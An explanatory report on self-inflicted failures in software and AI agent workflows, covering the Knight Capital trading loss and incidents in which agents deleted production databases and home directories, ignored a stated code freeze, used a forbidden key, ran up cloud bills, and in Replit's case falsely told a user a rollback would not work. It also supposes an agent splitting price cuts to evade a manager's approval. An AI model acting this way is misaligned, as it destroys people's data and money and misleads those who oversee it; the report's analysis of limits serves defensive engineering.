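# Operational resilience and cyber defence: how AI workflows cause harm with no attacker involved

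## What separates an attack from a self-inflicted failure?

A self-inflicted failure is harm that a computer system causes through its own operation, without an adversary triggering it. An attack is harm caused by an adversary, a party that deliberately tries to make the system fail or to misuse it, and that adapts to its defences. Both can end in the same loss, such as an empty database, a huge bill or a service that nobody can reach. Cyber defence prevents, detects and responds to attacks, so it starts from the adversary. The distinction is much older than AI, but it matters more now that companies let language models act on live systems with working passwords, because much of what can go wrong there needs no adversary.

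### The parts of a workflow

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Suppose a clothing shop asks an agent to cut the prices of last winter's coats by a fifth. The model only produces text, so it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, such as one that sets the price of item 4471 to 80. An ordinary program reads the request and changes the shop's database. The program accesses the database with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets software act on a system. If the shop has supplied the password its own staff use, the agent can do anything the staff can do, not just change coat prices.

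Production is the live shop that customers buy from. Staging is a copy, perhaps with made-up customers, where staff try out changes first. To a program, the only difference between the two may be an address and a password.

The workflow consists of the agent's task, tools, permissions, data and checks, and the people around it, such as the manager who looks over the new prices on Monday. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, insist on this wider unit. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed.

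In this report, a limit is anything that restricts what a workflow can do regardless of the model's output, such as a database rule that refuses any price cut above 30 per cent. The blast radius is the most that a single mistaken action can damage. If the workflow uses the staff password, the blast radius is every price in the shop. A password that opens only the coat list reduces it to the prices of coats.

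### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had a vocabulary for this long before AI agents. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to give reliability and security specialists a shared set of terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error, so identifying a fault requires someone to decide what the cause was.

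In the coat example, suppose the programmer who built the price tool made it read prices in cents, while the agent works in dollars. That mismatch is a fault, and it lies dormant until the first tool call activates it. The database then lists a coat at 80 cents, which is an error. If the manager spots the error before the shop opens, there is still no failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure, because a safeguard catches them, something overwrites the wrong value, or no one ever needs it. The failure comes when a customer sees the price. The chain can then start again in the next system, because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. The invoicing software reads the 80-cent price, works as designed, and bills the wrong amount.

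They also measure failure against the system's purpose, which can differ from its written specification. A system can meet its specification exactly and still fail, and people may recognise the failure only from its consequences. Anyone who gives an agent a loosely worded task runs this risk.

The taxonomy then divides human-made faults by objective. People introduce malicious faults to cause harm, and all others are nonmalicious. Nonmalicious faults include mistakes, where the person is unaware of what they are doing, and bad decisions, where the person acts deliberately but chooses wrongly. For example, an operator who knowingly breaks a procedure without realizing what damage could follow has committed a nonmalicious fault.

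In these terms, an attack is a malicious external fault. It usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. The vulnerability is typically an honest mistake, such as a program that fails to check the length of its input. The same mistake can therefore allow an attack or cause a self-inflicted failure.

The 2004 scheme's categories depend on what people wanted, so an agent that breaks a rule to get its job done doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The closest is probably the operator who breaks procedure but means no harm.

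### Safety and security: two questions about one loss

If the shop loses money by selling 500 coats at 80 cents each, safety analysts ask how that could happen with everyone doing their job, while security analysts ask who could cause it and how.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, the system's state. They define integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system, but for security they narrow "improper" to "unauthorised". An agent that ruins the price list with a valid password has made an alteration that is improper but, under the database's access controls, authorised. The shop has lost the integrity of its data without a breach of security in this narrow sense.

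*The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, the opening chapter of a 2020 book by Google engineers, describes the same divide, using "reliability" where others use "safety". The key difference is again whether there is a malicious adversary, and the chapter notes that designing for reliability can conflict with designing for security. For example, an electronic door lock that opens when the power fails lets people out of a burning building, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power.

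The adversary changes the arithmetic as well. If two checks each miss one bad change in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will miss the same change about once in ten thousand. Reliability engineers lean on this sort of reasoning all the time. An adversary who knows both checks goes looking for the change that gets past both, and the multiplication no longer means anything. (It is shaky for agents even without an adversary. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so using one to check another may buy less than it seems to.)

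Measures against attackers can also make an accident worse. In September 2012, Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the company buses had changed. So many people looked it up that an internal password manager built for a small group of administrators went down, and its backup copy failed the same way. Restarting it required a smart card, and the cards were kept in safes. An engineer in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. Colleagues eventually opened it with a power drill, then needed another hour to discover that the card had been in the reader the wrong way round.

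### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Google lost some hours and a safe in its outage. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of its own software, also with no attacker and with no AI involved. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

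Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function named Power Peg but left the code on the servers. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The unused code did no harm, but if anything called it, it would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

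In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July staff installed the code on the eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

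On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. It sent out millions of child orders for 212 parent orders, and in about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and about $3.15 billion short. Its eventual loss averaged around $10 million for each minute the router ran.

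Knight's case closely fits the chain of fault, error and failure. The disabled counter was a fault that lay dormant for seven years. Leaving the old code in place was a bad decision in the 2004 taxonomy's sense, since Knight chose to do it, while missing the server was a mistake. The reused flag activated all these faults. The error was that the router treated filled orders as unfilled, and the failure was the flood of orders, which became a fault for everyone else in the market. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

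Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the trouble started, engineers tried to fix it on the live system. One attempt removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

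Knight's customer interface and order management system both checked for erroneous orders, but they sat upstream of SMARS, the router where the orders went wrong. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, and had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. A cap on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212. An internal account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that raised no alarms, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

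The SEC's order is perhaps not a neutral history, because a regulator enforcing a rule about controls will tend to find missing controls. Still, its central judgement, that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure, is hard to dispute. Knight had also had an earlier failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem without asking what other systems might send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

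### Telling the two apart

If the technician had skipped the eighth server on purpose, the first 45 minutes would have looked the same. Heather Adkins, who leads Google's Office of Cybersecurity Resilience, says in The Prodcast's *The One With Heather Adkins*, recorded in November 2025, that a wrong number in a configuration file can take down a website whether someone entered it by accident or on purpose. Peer review helps in both cases, but the response differs. After an accident, her colleagues want to fix the cause as fast as they can. With an intruder, they first have to work out what else the intruder has touched and how they will react, and consider that the intruder may be reading the incident log.

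| | Attack | Self-inflicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A party who wants the harm and can pick the moment and the weak spot | An ordinary task, software change or rush of traffic that activates a dormant fault |
| What signal it leaves | Signs of intrusion, which the adversary may hide; with a stolen credential, activity that can pass for normal use | Valid credentials and permitted commands; the signs are in volumes, costs and error messages |
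| What stops it | Shutting the adversary out, and limits on what a stolen credential can reach | Limits that hold whoever is acting, and a person or rule able to halt the system |
| What recovery must assume | The adversary may still be inside and will respond to the repair | Nobody is working against the repair, but the fault may exist elsewhere and a hasty fix can spread it |

The signal row is the least dependable. *The Intersection of Security and Reliability* notes that a victim may be unable to tell a flood of hostile traffic from a design flaw or a burst of real demand. When a small earthquake shook the San Francisco Bay Area in October 2019, the surge of queries to Google looked much like an attack.

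### Three cases to keep apart

With agents, two categories are not enough. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary. In misalignment the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In a mistake the system causes harm without realising it; their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. (They have a further group, structural risks, for harm that arises between many parties with no single one at fault.)

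An attack and a self-inflicted failure can look alike. Suppose an AI agent sets prices for a shop, and one morning every coat is on sale for next to nothing. A supplier may have hidden an instruction in a price file, which the agent followed. This would be the work of an outside adversary, a somewhat broader category than misuse because the supplier is not the user. The agent may instead have made an honest mistake, such as confusing dollars and cents. Or it may have known that cuts above 30 per cent needed the manager's approval, and made several smaller cuts in a row to avoid asking. No outsider would then be involved, and the agent need not have wanted any harm, but it would have knowingly exceeded a limit. In all three cases, the database log could show valid price changes made under the same password.

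The word "knowingly" is hard to apply. Shah and colleagues use it very broadly, to include even a learned bias that works like an instinct and harm that the model doesn't try to hide. Pan and colleagues judge conduct instead, asking whether the agent's loop ran its checks and stopping rules and, separately, whether the resulting actions stayed within the agent's authority. Conduct is far easier to establish from records than knowledge. But an agent that mistakes production for staging also acts outside its authority, so the conduct test can show that an agent exceeded its authority without showing which of the three cases it was.

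The cases can also mix, as Shah and colleagues say of their own categories. For example, the supplier's trick and the confusion over cents both do more damage if the agent holds the full staff password.

Their paper then sets mistakes aside because, they argue, standard safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones when there is no adversary. They are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity, and a company's lost database is far below that scale. The argument also depends on somebody doing the standard engineering, and nobody at Knight had done it for the one router that mattered.

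## How does a routine task end in deleted data?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. No attacker was involved. The agent had a minor task to do in the staging environment, and it deleted the database with one command in nine seconds. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, in which he blamed the companies that supplied his tools. The hosting provider, Railway, replied a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by an employee, Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on most of the steps.

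### One call to Railway

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to Crane, the agent was working in staging when it ran into a credential that did not match. Instead of stopping to ask, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. A volume is the virtual disk where a hosted database keeps its files.

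To do that, the agent needed a credential for Railway, and it found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The token could also delete volumes, which Crane says he did not know.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, an instruction to delete a volume, and the ID of a production volume. Neither account explains how the agent came to use a production ID while working in staging. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, as it would have for a company's own automated script.

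If a PocketOS employee had deleted the volume on Railway's website, the data would have stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API had no such delay. When Crane complained publicly, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but it was how the API normally worked. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer, antjanlaban, had used the same API call to try to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleted the one that held production data (*Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee answered that the API deletes immediately and permanently, as its documentation stated, and that the 48 hours applied only to the website. Antjanlaban did not mention an agent, so people could evidently make this mistake too.

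PocketOS's backups disappeared along with the volume. Railway's documentation page *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane says Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so one deletion could remove both. In Abdelwahab's milder account, the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Either way, the newest backup PocketOS's staff could get that Saturday was three months old.

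The agent mistakenly deleted a production volume while trying to repair something in staging. The conditions that made this so damaging already existed, as the old code did on Knight Capital's servers. A token with excessive permissions was stored in a file, the API deleted data immediately, and the backups were deleted along with the data.

The call would have failed with a token that could not delete volumes. The two accounts differ mainly on whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane says that Railway did not let customers restrict tokens and that every token was "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab says that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, one project or even one environment, such as staging. The token in the file was the broadest kind, and he concedes that Railway's token-creation page made that kind the easiest to choose.

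Crane seems to be wrong that no restriction existed, but the restrictions Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens might not have prevented the deletion. They limit where a token works, and Crane also complained about what a token is allowed to do there. A token for managing a live service's web addresses would presumably need access to production, and might still have been able to delete the production volume.

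### What PocketOS lost, and for how long

Reports of the incident differ on the date, the outage and the loss. The deletion happened on 24 April. Crane, posting on Saturday 25 April, said it happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is listed under 27 April, when the story was already in the news.

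The OECD and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage. The figure appears to come from Crane's post, where he writes that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again by then on the three-month-old backup, so the full outage was shorter than 30 hours, though Crane does not say by how much. The gap in the data lasted longer than 30 hours.

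Because of that gap, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its restored database, but its payment processor kept billing them.

The missing data came back on Sunday 26 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, quotes Crane saying that Cooper "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data again. Crane's account is stronger evidence because he had been Railway's angriest critic and had talked to lawyers. Reports of months of lost data describe the situation on Saturday, before the data was restored.

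Recovery was possible because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. PocketOS could not reach these copies itself, and for more than a day nobody at Railway could tell Crane whether they would help. Other customers did worse. The employee who answered antjanlaban called the deletion permanent, and nothing in that thread shows anyone trying the offsite copies. Later, a customer who had wiped the tables inside a database but left the volume in place asked for the same recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway staff replied that the cases were "very different" because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway had a snapshot for that kind of event.

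Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion, including deletions of backups, by 48 hours. If that delay had been in place in April, Crane could have undone the agent's mistake.

### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests. Unlike PocketOS, the application did not have separate staging and production environments. Lemkin told the agent he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, but it still ran a command that wiped his production database.

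When a software company freezes its code, it usually enforces the freeze, for example by withdrawing staff's permission to install new versions, so that an engineer who tries gets an error message. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still write to the production database, and the instruction not to do so was one more input to the model, alongside the task and the error messages. Models follow such instructions most of the time, so people can easily mistake them for enforced limits.

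Giving the agent read-only access to the live database, or a separate development database to work on, would have enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would take the second approach, automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

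Lemkin got his data back through Replit's rollback function. He nearly didn't try it, because the agent had told him it would not work.

### The wrong home directory

A year later, the same kind of loss happened on people's own computers. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs in its coding agent, Codex. Within a week, three developers had publicly described losing data to Sol.

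The first was Matt Shumer, a technology investor. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, on 10 July Codex was working on his Mac in a high-autonomy mode and had handed a review to a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of a job. During a cleanup, the sub-agent ran rm -rf on Shumer's entire home directory, which holds a user's documents, photos and settings. This command deletes a folder and everything in it without moving anything to the Trash. Shumer stopped the command, but most of his files were already gone.

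*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes the other two cases. Joey Kudish said the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not asked for. A sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a production database.

On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions after the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (Willison, 2026). He said they were most common when the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without its sandbox or auto review, an automatic check on risky actions. The model would try to redefine $HOME to create a temporary directory, then delete the user's real home directory instead, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

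$HOME is an environment variable, a named value that the command line passes to each program it starts. It holds the location of the user's home directory, such as /Users/anna. Many programs store their settings in whatever folder $HOME points to. A programmer who wants a test to leave nothing behind can therefore point $HOME at an empty temporary folder, run the test, and delete the folder.

Redefining $HOME is risky because the new value may last for only one command. Suppose an agent redefines $HOME in one command-line session and runs the command to delete $HOME in another. The second session still has the original value, so the command applies to /Users/anna. Sottiaux's statement doesn't explain how the mix-up happened, but it could easily have happened this way, and a careless human could make the same mistake. The hazard isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes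 a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a similar loss, with an Anthropic model, to a "variable collision".

The sandbox would have stopped the deletion of a home directory. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in its normal mode asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace, the project folder the user has given it. Shumer acknowledged using full access, which removes that restriction.

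Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's loss but not Lemos's. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects the explanation to Shumer's case. Lemos posted a screenshot in which the agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Such tests check how a program works with its database, and they often empty the tables first to start from a known state, which is harmless on a test copy. The missing limit in Lemos's case was a test setup with no access to the production database.

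Kudish recovered his files from backups. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes two other developers' losses as irreversible. On a personal computer there is usually no hosting company with an offsite copy, so recovery depends on whether the owner made a backup the agent could not reach.

OpenAI did not put all the blame on its users. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as writing that the company does not want this behaviour even from a model in full-access mode. He promised new standing instructions for the model, a push towards safer settings, and more safeguards in the software around it. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a Codex update released the same day expanded the list of deletion commands that Codex recognises as dangerous to include variants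 such as rm -r -f, which does the same as rm -rf. By Vaughan's account, the earlier list already covered rm -rf, the form used on Shumer's Mac, so the longer list alone would probably not have saved his files.

More fixes followed in August, though the accounts of them are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of reporting by The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before carrying it out, and that OpenAI has closed a route by which full access could be turned on unintentionally. If that route was open in July, some users may have run Codex outside a sandbox without choosing to. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief news digest, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME and gave the model further safety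 training.

Verifying the target limits what the model can do if the software around the model does the verifying. Closing the accidental route to full access also limits it. The new instruction and the extra training only make the mistake less likely, and an instruction was the only thing protecting Lemkin's database from Replit's agent.

Reports of damage have continued since. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger blames a newer OpenAI model for more than $10,000 of harm. This is a single complaint, and the harm may have a different cause.

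### What a confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply, which became the most widely quoted part of the story, included statements that the agent had guessed and had not checked, and the line "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as an admission by "the agent on the record, in writing".

When a user asks an agent why it deleted data, the reply is best treated as generated text. The software sends the model the conversation so far, usually including the commands the agent ran and their results, with the question at the end, and the model produces a plausible continuation. It can describe the commands accurately because they are in the text it was sent. But it has no dependable record of the calculation that led it to pick one command over another, apart from any reasoning it wrote down at the time. So it composes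 a reason afterwards, from much the same material that a human reader of the log would have. When that material includes a list of strict rules, a deleted database and an angry question, the model is very likely to produce an apology that goes through the rules one by one, whatever actually led to the command.

Parts of the PocketOS reply can still be checked. The request to Railway shows that the agent ran a destructive command nobody had asked for, and the log should show whether it opened Railway's documentation first. But the agent also explained why it acted, saying it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. No record outside the reply supports that explanation, unless the agent wrote something similar before it acted.

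The rule, as the agent quoted it in its reply, forbids destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent arguably broke the spirit of the rule, and perhaps other rules in Crane's configuration, but it described this as a plain violation.

It also leaves open whether the agent made an honest mistake or knowingly exceeded its authority. The agent claimed both in its reply, and Crane could probably have gotten more of either explanation by wording his question differently.

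Anyone who accepts the confession as the explanation is also likely to overlook causes outside the agent. The confession does not mention that a token for managing web addresses could delete a database, that the API deleted data immediately, or that deleting the volume also deleted the backups. Without needing to know what the agent had "thought", Railway addressed the last two problems and Abdelwahab promised to revisit how customers choose tokens.

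The Replit agent's account of the deletion was contrite and fluent, but it included the false statement that a rollback would not work. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on data that the rollback function could restore.

Asking a model to read a log is more useful. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis after Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted most of a user's Mac. Working from the user's log, Claude picked out a command that was meant to delete three project folders but ended in ~/, which is shorthand for the home directory. Anyone who knows the notation can look at the command and see that the diagnosis is right. It doesn't matter that a model of the same family had caused the damage, because the evidence is the command itself. (Claude's added remark that the agent had included the ~/ "accidentally" is again a guess at a reason.)

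Session logs don't always show how data was lost. In September 2026 a contributor to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that the contents of a friend's Documents folder on a Mac had disappeared on the day Codex was first used there. The sandbox was on and Codex was set to ask for approval. The session log contained no command to delete or move the folder, and the cause remains unknown. If the friend had asked Codex why it deleted the files, it might well have apologised, but an apology would not have been evidence that it had deleted them.

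## Which missing limits turn a small error into a large loss?

A single command emptied PocketOS's database, and another deleted most of Matt Shumer's files. An agent can also do damage in small steps, in which case the loss depends on how fast it works and how long it continues.

Suppose the clothing shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent treats any two customers with the same surname and postcode as one person, so it starts deleting the records of married couples and siblings, 50 a minute. Half an hour later a customer phones because she can't log in, and the manager stops the agent. By then it has wrongly deleted 1,500 records. The rough formula is:

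loss before a stop ≈ action rate × time to notice × loss per action

In the shop, that is 50 records a minute × 30 minutes × 1 record. The formula doesn't include how serious the original error was. Strictly, the time should run until the agent stops, which can be long after somebody notices the error, as it was at Knight Capital.

A workflow is poorly bounded if nothing outside the model keeps these numbers small. Six things can do that: a limit on the agent's authority, a limit on its scope, a cap on how much work it can do, reversible actions, a stopping rule, and up-to-date information.

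### How likely is an error in the first place?

If each action goes wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in 10,000 actions. A clerk with the same error rate who handles 50 records a day would take 200 working days to handle 10,000, while an agent handling 50 a minute would take three hours and twenty minutes.

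The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong action doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong. The shop's agent breaks this assumption, because all 1,500 deletions come from one bad matching rule. In the extreme case, an agent picks one rule, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking wrongly, and applies it to 10,000 records. The chance of any error is then only 0.01 per cent, but an error affects every record. The average is still one wrong record per run, the same as with independent errors at that rate. Most shops can tolerate an occasional wrong record, but few could cope with losing the whole list even once.

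Copying can also turn a small error into a large loss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an automated tool that inserted the same faulty line into eight scripts of an AI assistant system. The line crashed in all eight, but a safeguard that let work continue after errors made each script skip a new validation step, and every test still passed.

The error rate can also rise during a run. The model later reads the agent's earlier output, so one mistake may make the next more likely.

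### The six limits

Authority is what the agent's credentials permit. The database checks every command against the credential's permissions and refuses any they don't cover. If the shop's agent could label records as suspected duplicates but not delete them, the shop would have 1,500 wrong labels but would still have all its customer records. PocketOS's token had far more authority than its purpose required.

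Scope is the set of systems an agent can reach. Even with a powerful password, an agent can't harm a database that its network connection doesn't reach. If the shop's agent could reach only one branch's list of 400 customers, it would run out of records after eight minutes. Small errors in scope can also cause failures. In the system Wu studied, the agent finished a task and saved its notes under a filename that the software reserved for control instructions. Because the file was no longer empty, the software prompted the model to answer with a fixed acknowledgement, which another component removed before sending. The user got no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

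Limits on quantity cover the rate of actions, the money spent and the number of repetitions. Slowing the shop's agent to two deletions a minute would cut the loss to 60 records, provided someone still notices after half an hour. A cap of 200 deletions for the whole task is stronger because it holds even if nobody notices.

An action does less damage if it can be reversed. If the shop can restore deleted records, it loses an hour of work and perhaps annoys some customers, but it can restore them only if copies exist. The longest failure in Wu's study was a backup to an external drive, which kept failing for 60 days. The Mac's privacy controls were blocking both the scheduled job and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal during the diagnosis.

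A stopping rule halts the work when a condition is met, without waiting for a person. The shop's database could suspend the agent after it had deleted one per cent of all customers, or as soon as it tried to delete anyone who had bought something that week. The second rule is better at catching this mistake because it tests whether the deletions make sense instead of counting them.

The last limit, freshness, is how old the agent's information can be when it acts. Suppose the agent lists the duplicates at nine and deletes them at noon. In between, an employee merges some of the pairs by hand, so a record that was a spare at nine is the only one left at noon. A database can prevent this by rejecting a deletion if the record has changed since the agent read it. The manager's information can be stale too. If the manager's screen updates once an hour, the agent can delete 3,000 records before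 the manager sees the first sign of a problem.

### Loops, retries and bills

An agent's model requests a tool call, receives the result, and then requests the next. The work ends when the model stops requesting tool calls or the surrounding software stops the agent. A runaway loop occurs when neither happens. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, a review of earlier research, Vinay (2025) points out that looping produces no failure signal of its own, so it tends to show up indirectly, as a timeout or an unexplained stall.

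The loss from a loop depends on what it repeats. Setting a coat's price to 80 ten times has the same effect as setting it once, but starting five rented servers ten times leaves the shop paying for fifty. An agent can easily repeat a request like the second one if it succeeds but the confirmation arrives late or not at all, because the request looks like a failure in the text the agent has been given.

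Ordinary software multiplies requests too. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services, gives the example of a database under three layers of software: the code in the user's browser, the front-end server and the back-end server. Each layer makes up to four attempts, one original and three retries. When the database fails, the back end tries it four times for each request from the front end, and the front end sends four requests for each one from the browser. The browser also tries four times, so one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. If an agent sits on top of that stack and also tries four times, the total is 256, though the agent's log shows only four calls.

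Retries are most harmful when overload caused the failure. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with the next 10,100, so it rejects 200, and then 300. Cutting the original traffic to 9,000 requests a second may not end the outage, because the server may spend much of its capacity on requests that will fail anyway. The simple formula assumes that the loss grows in a straight line, which is no longer true at that point.

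A spending limit should stop a runaway loop only if it uses current figures. In May 2026 an agent tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Its operator wanted an index of the network and had given the agent access to an account with Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five large servers and then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates of everything. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 reached their card. AWS later reduced it to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

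Some of the network's members deliberately misled the agent and ran up its costs, so they may be responsible for part of the bill. The original report, Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". The agent was still responsible for the oversized servers and the repeated template, and the missing limits would have mattered either way. InfoQ notes that AWS's billing figures can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS's budget alerts use those figures, so they can come too late to limit spending, whereas its activity log records a server launch within minutes.

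Improvado, a marketing data company, describes a smaller case. Its agents spent $1,768 in one night using a key, despite an instruction in their prompt not to touch it. They had hit an obstacle, found the working key in their environment and used it, and no alert fired. As with Lemkin's code freeze, the instruction was the only barrier. Improvado sells software and was writing to attract readers, but it had little to gain from inventing this story about itself.

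Even an official spending cap may fail. A user of Google's AI Studio complained in *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* that a research agent ran for 92 hours despite a cap of a few euros. The user had checked usage during earlier attempts and seen none recorded. If the cap relied on the same record, it would not have triggered, but this is one customer's account and the cause may be different.

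### When an error turns into a plausible report

In the running example, the size of the loss depends on that phone call after 30 minutes. If the agent had also sent the manager a note saying that it had removed the duplicates, the manager might not have looked any further. After 13 hours at the same rate, the agent would have deleted 39,000 records.

A silent failure is one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Wu, an independent researcher, studied silent failures in a personal assistant system that he built and runs. It has operated on one Mac since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect notes, analyse them and send him summaries. For the eight weeks from 9 April to 2 June, he wrote up all 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator looked healthy, and sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

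| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaved differently from the one used for development | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A monitoring script stopped at a character it could not read and stayed off for 7 days |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Software swallowed the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | An alert said "502: Bad Gateway" when the real cause was a used-up quota |
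| A model, or a fallback program, turned the error into false content | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| Somebody missed a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

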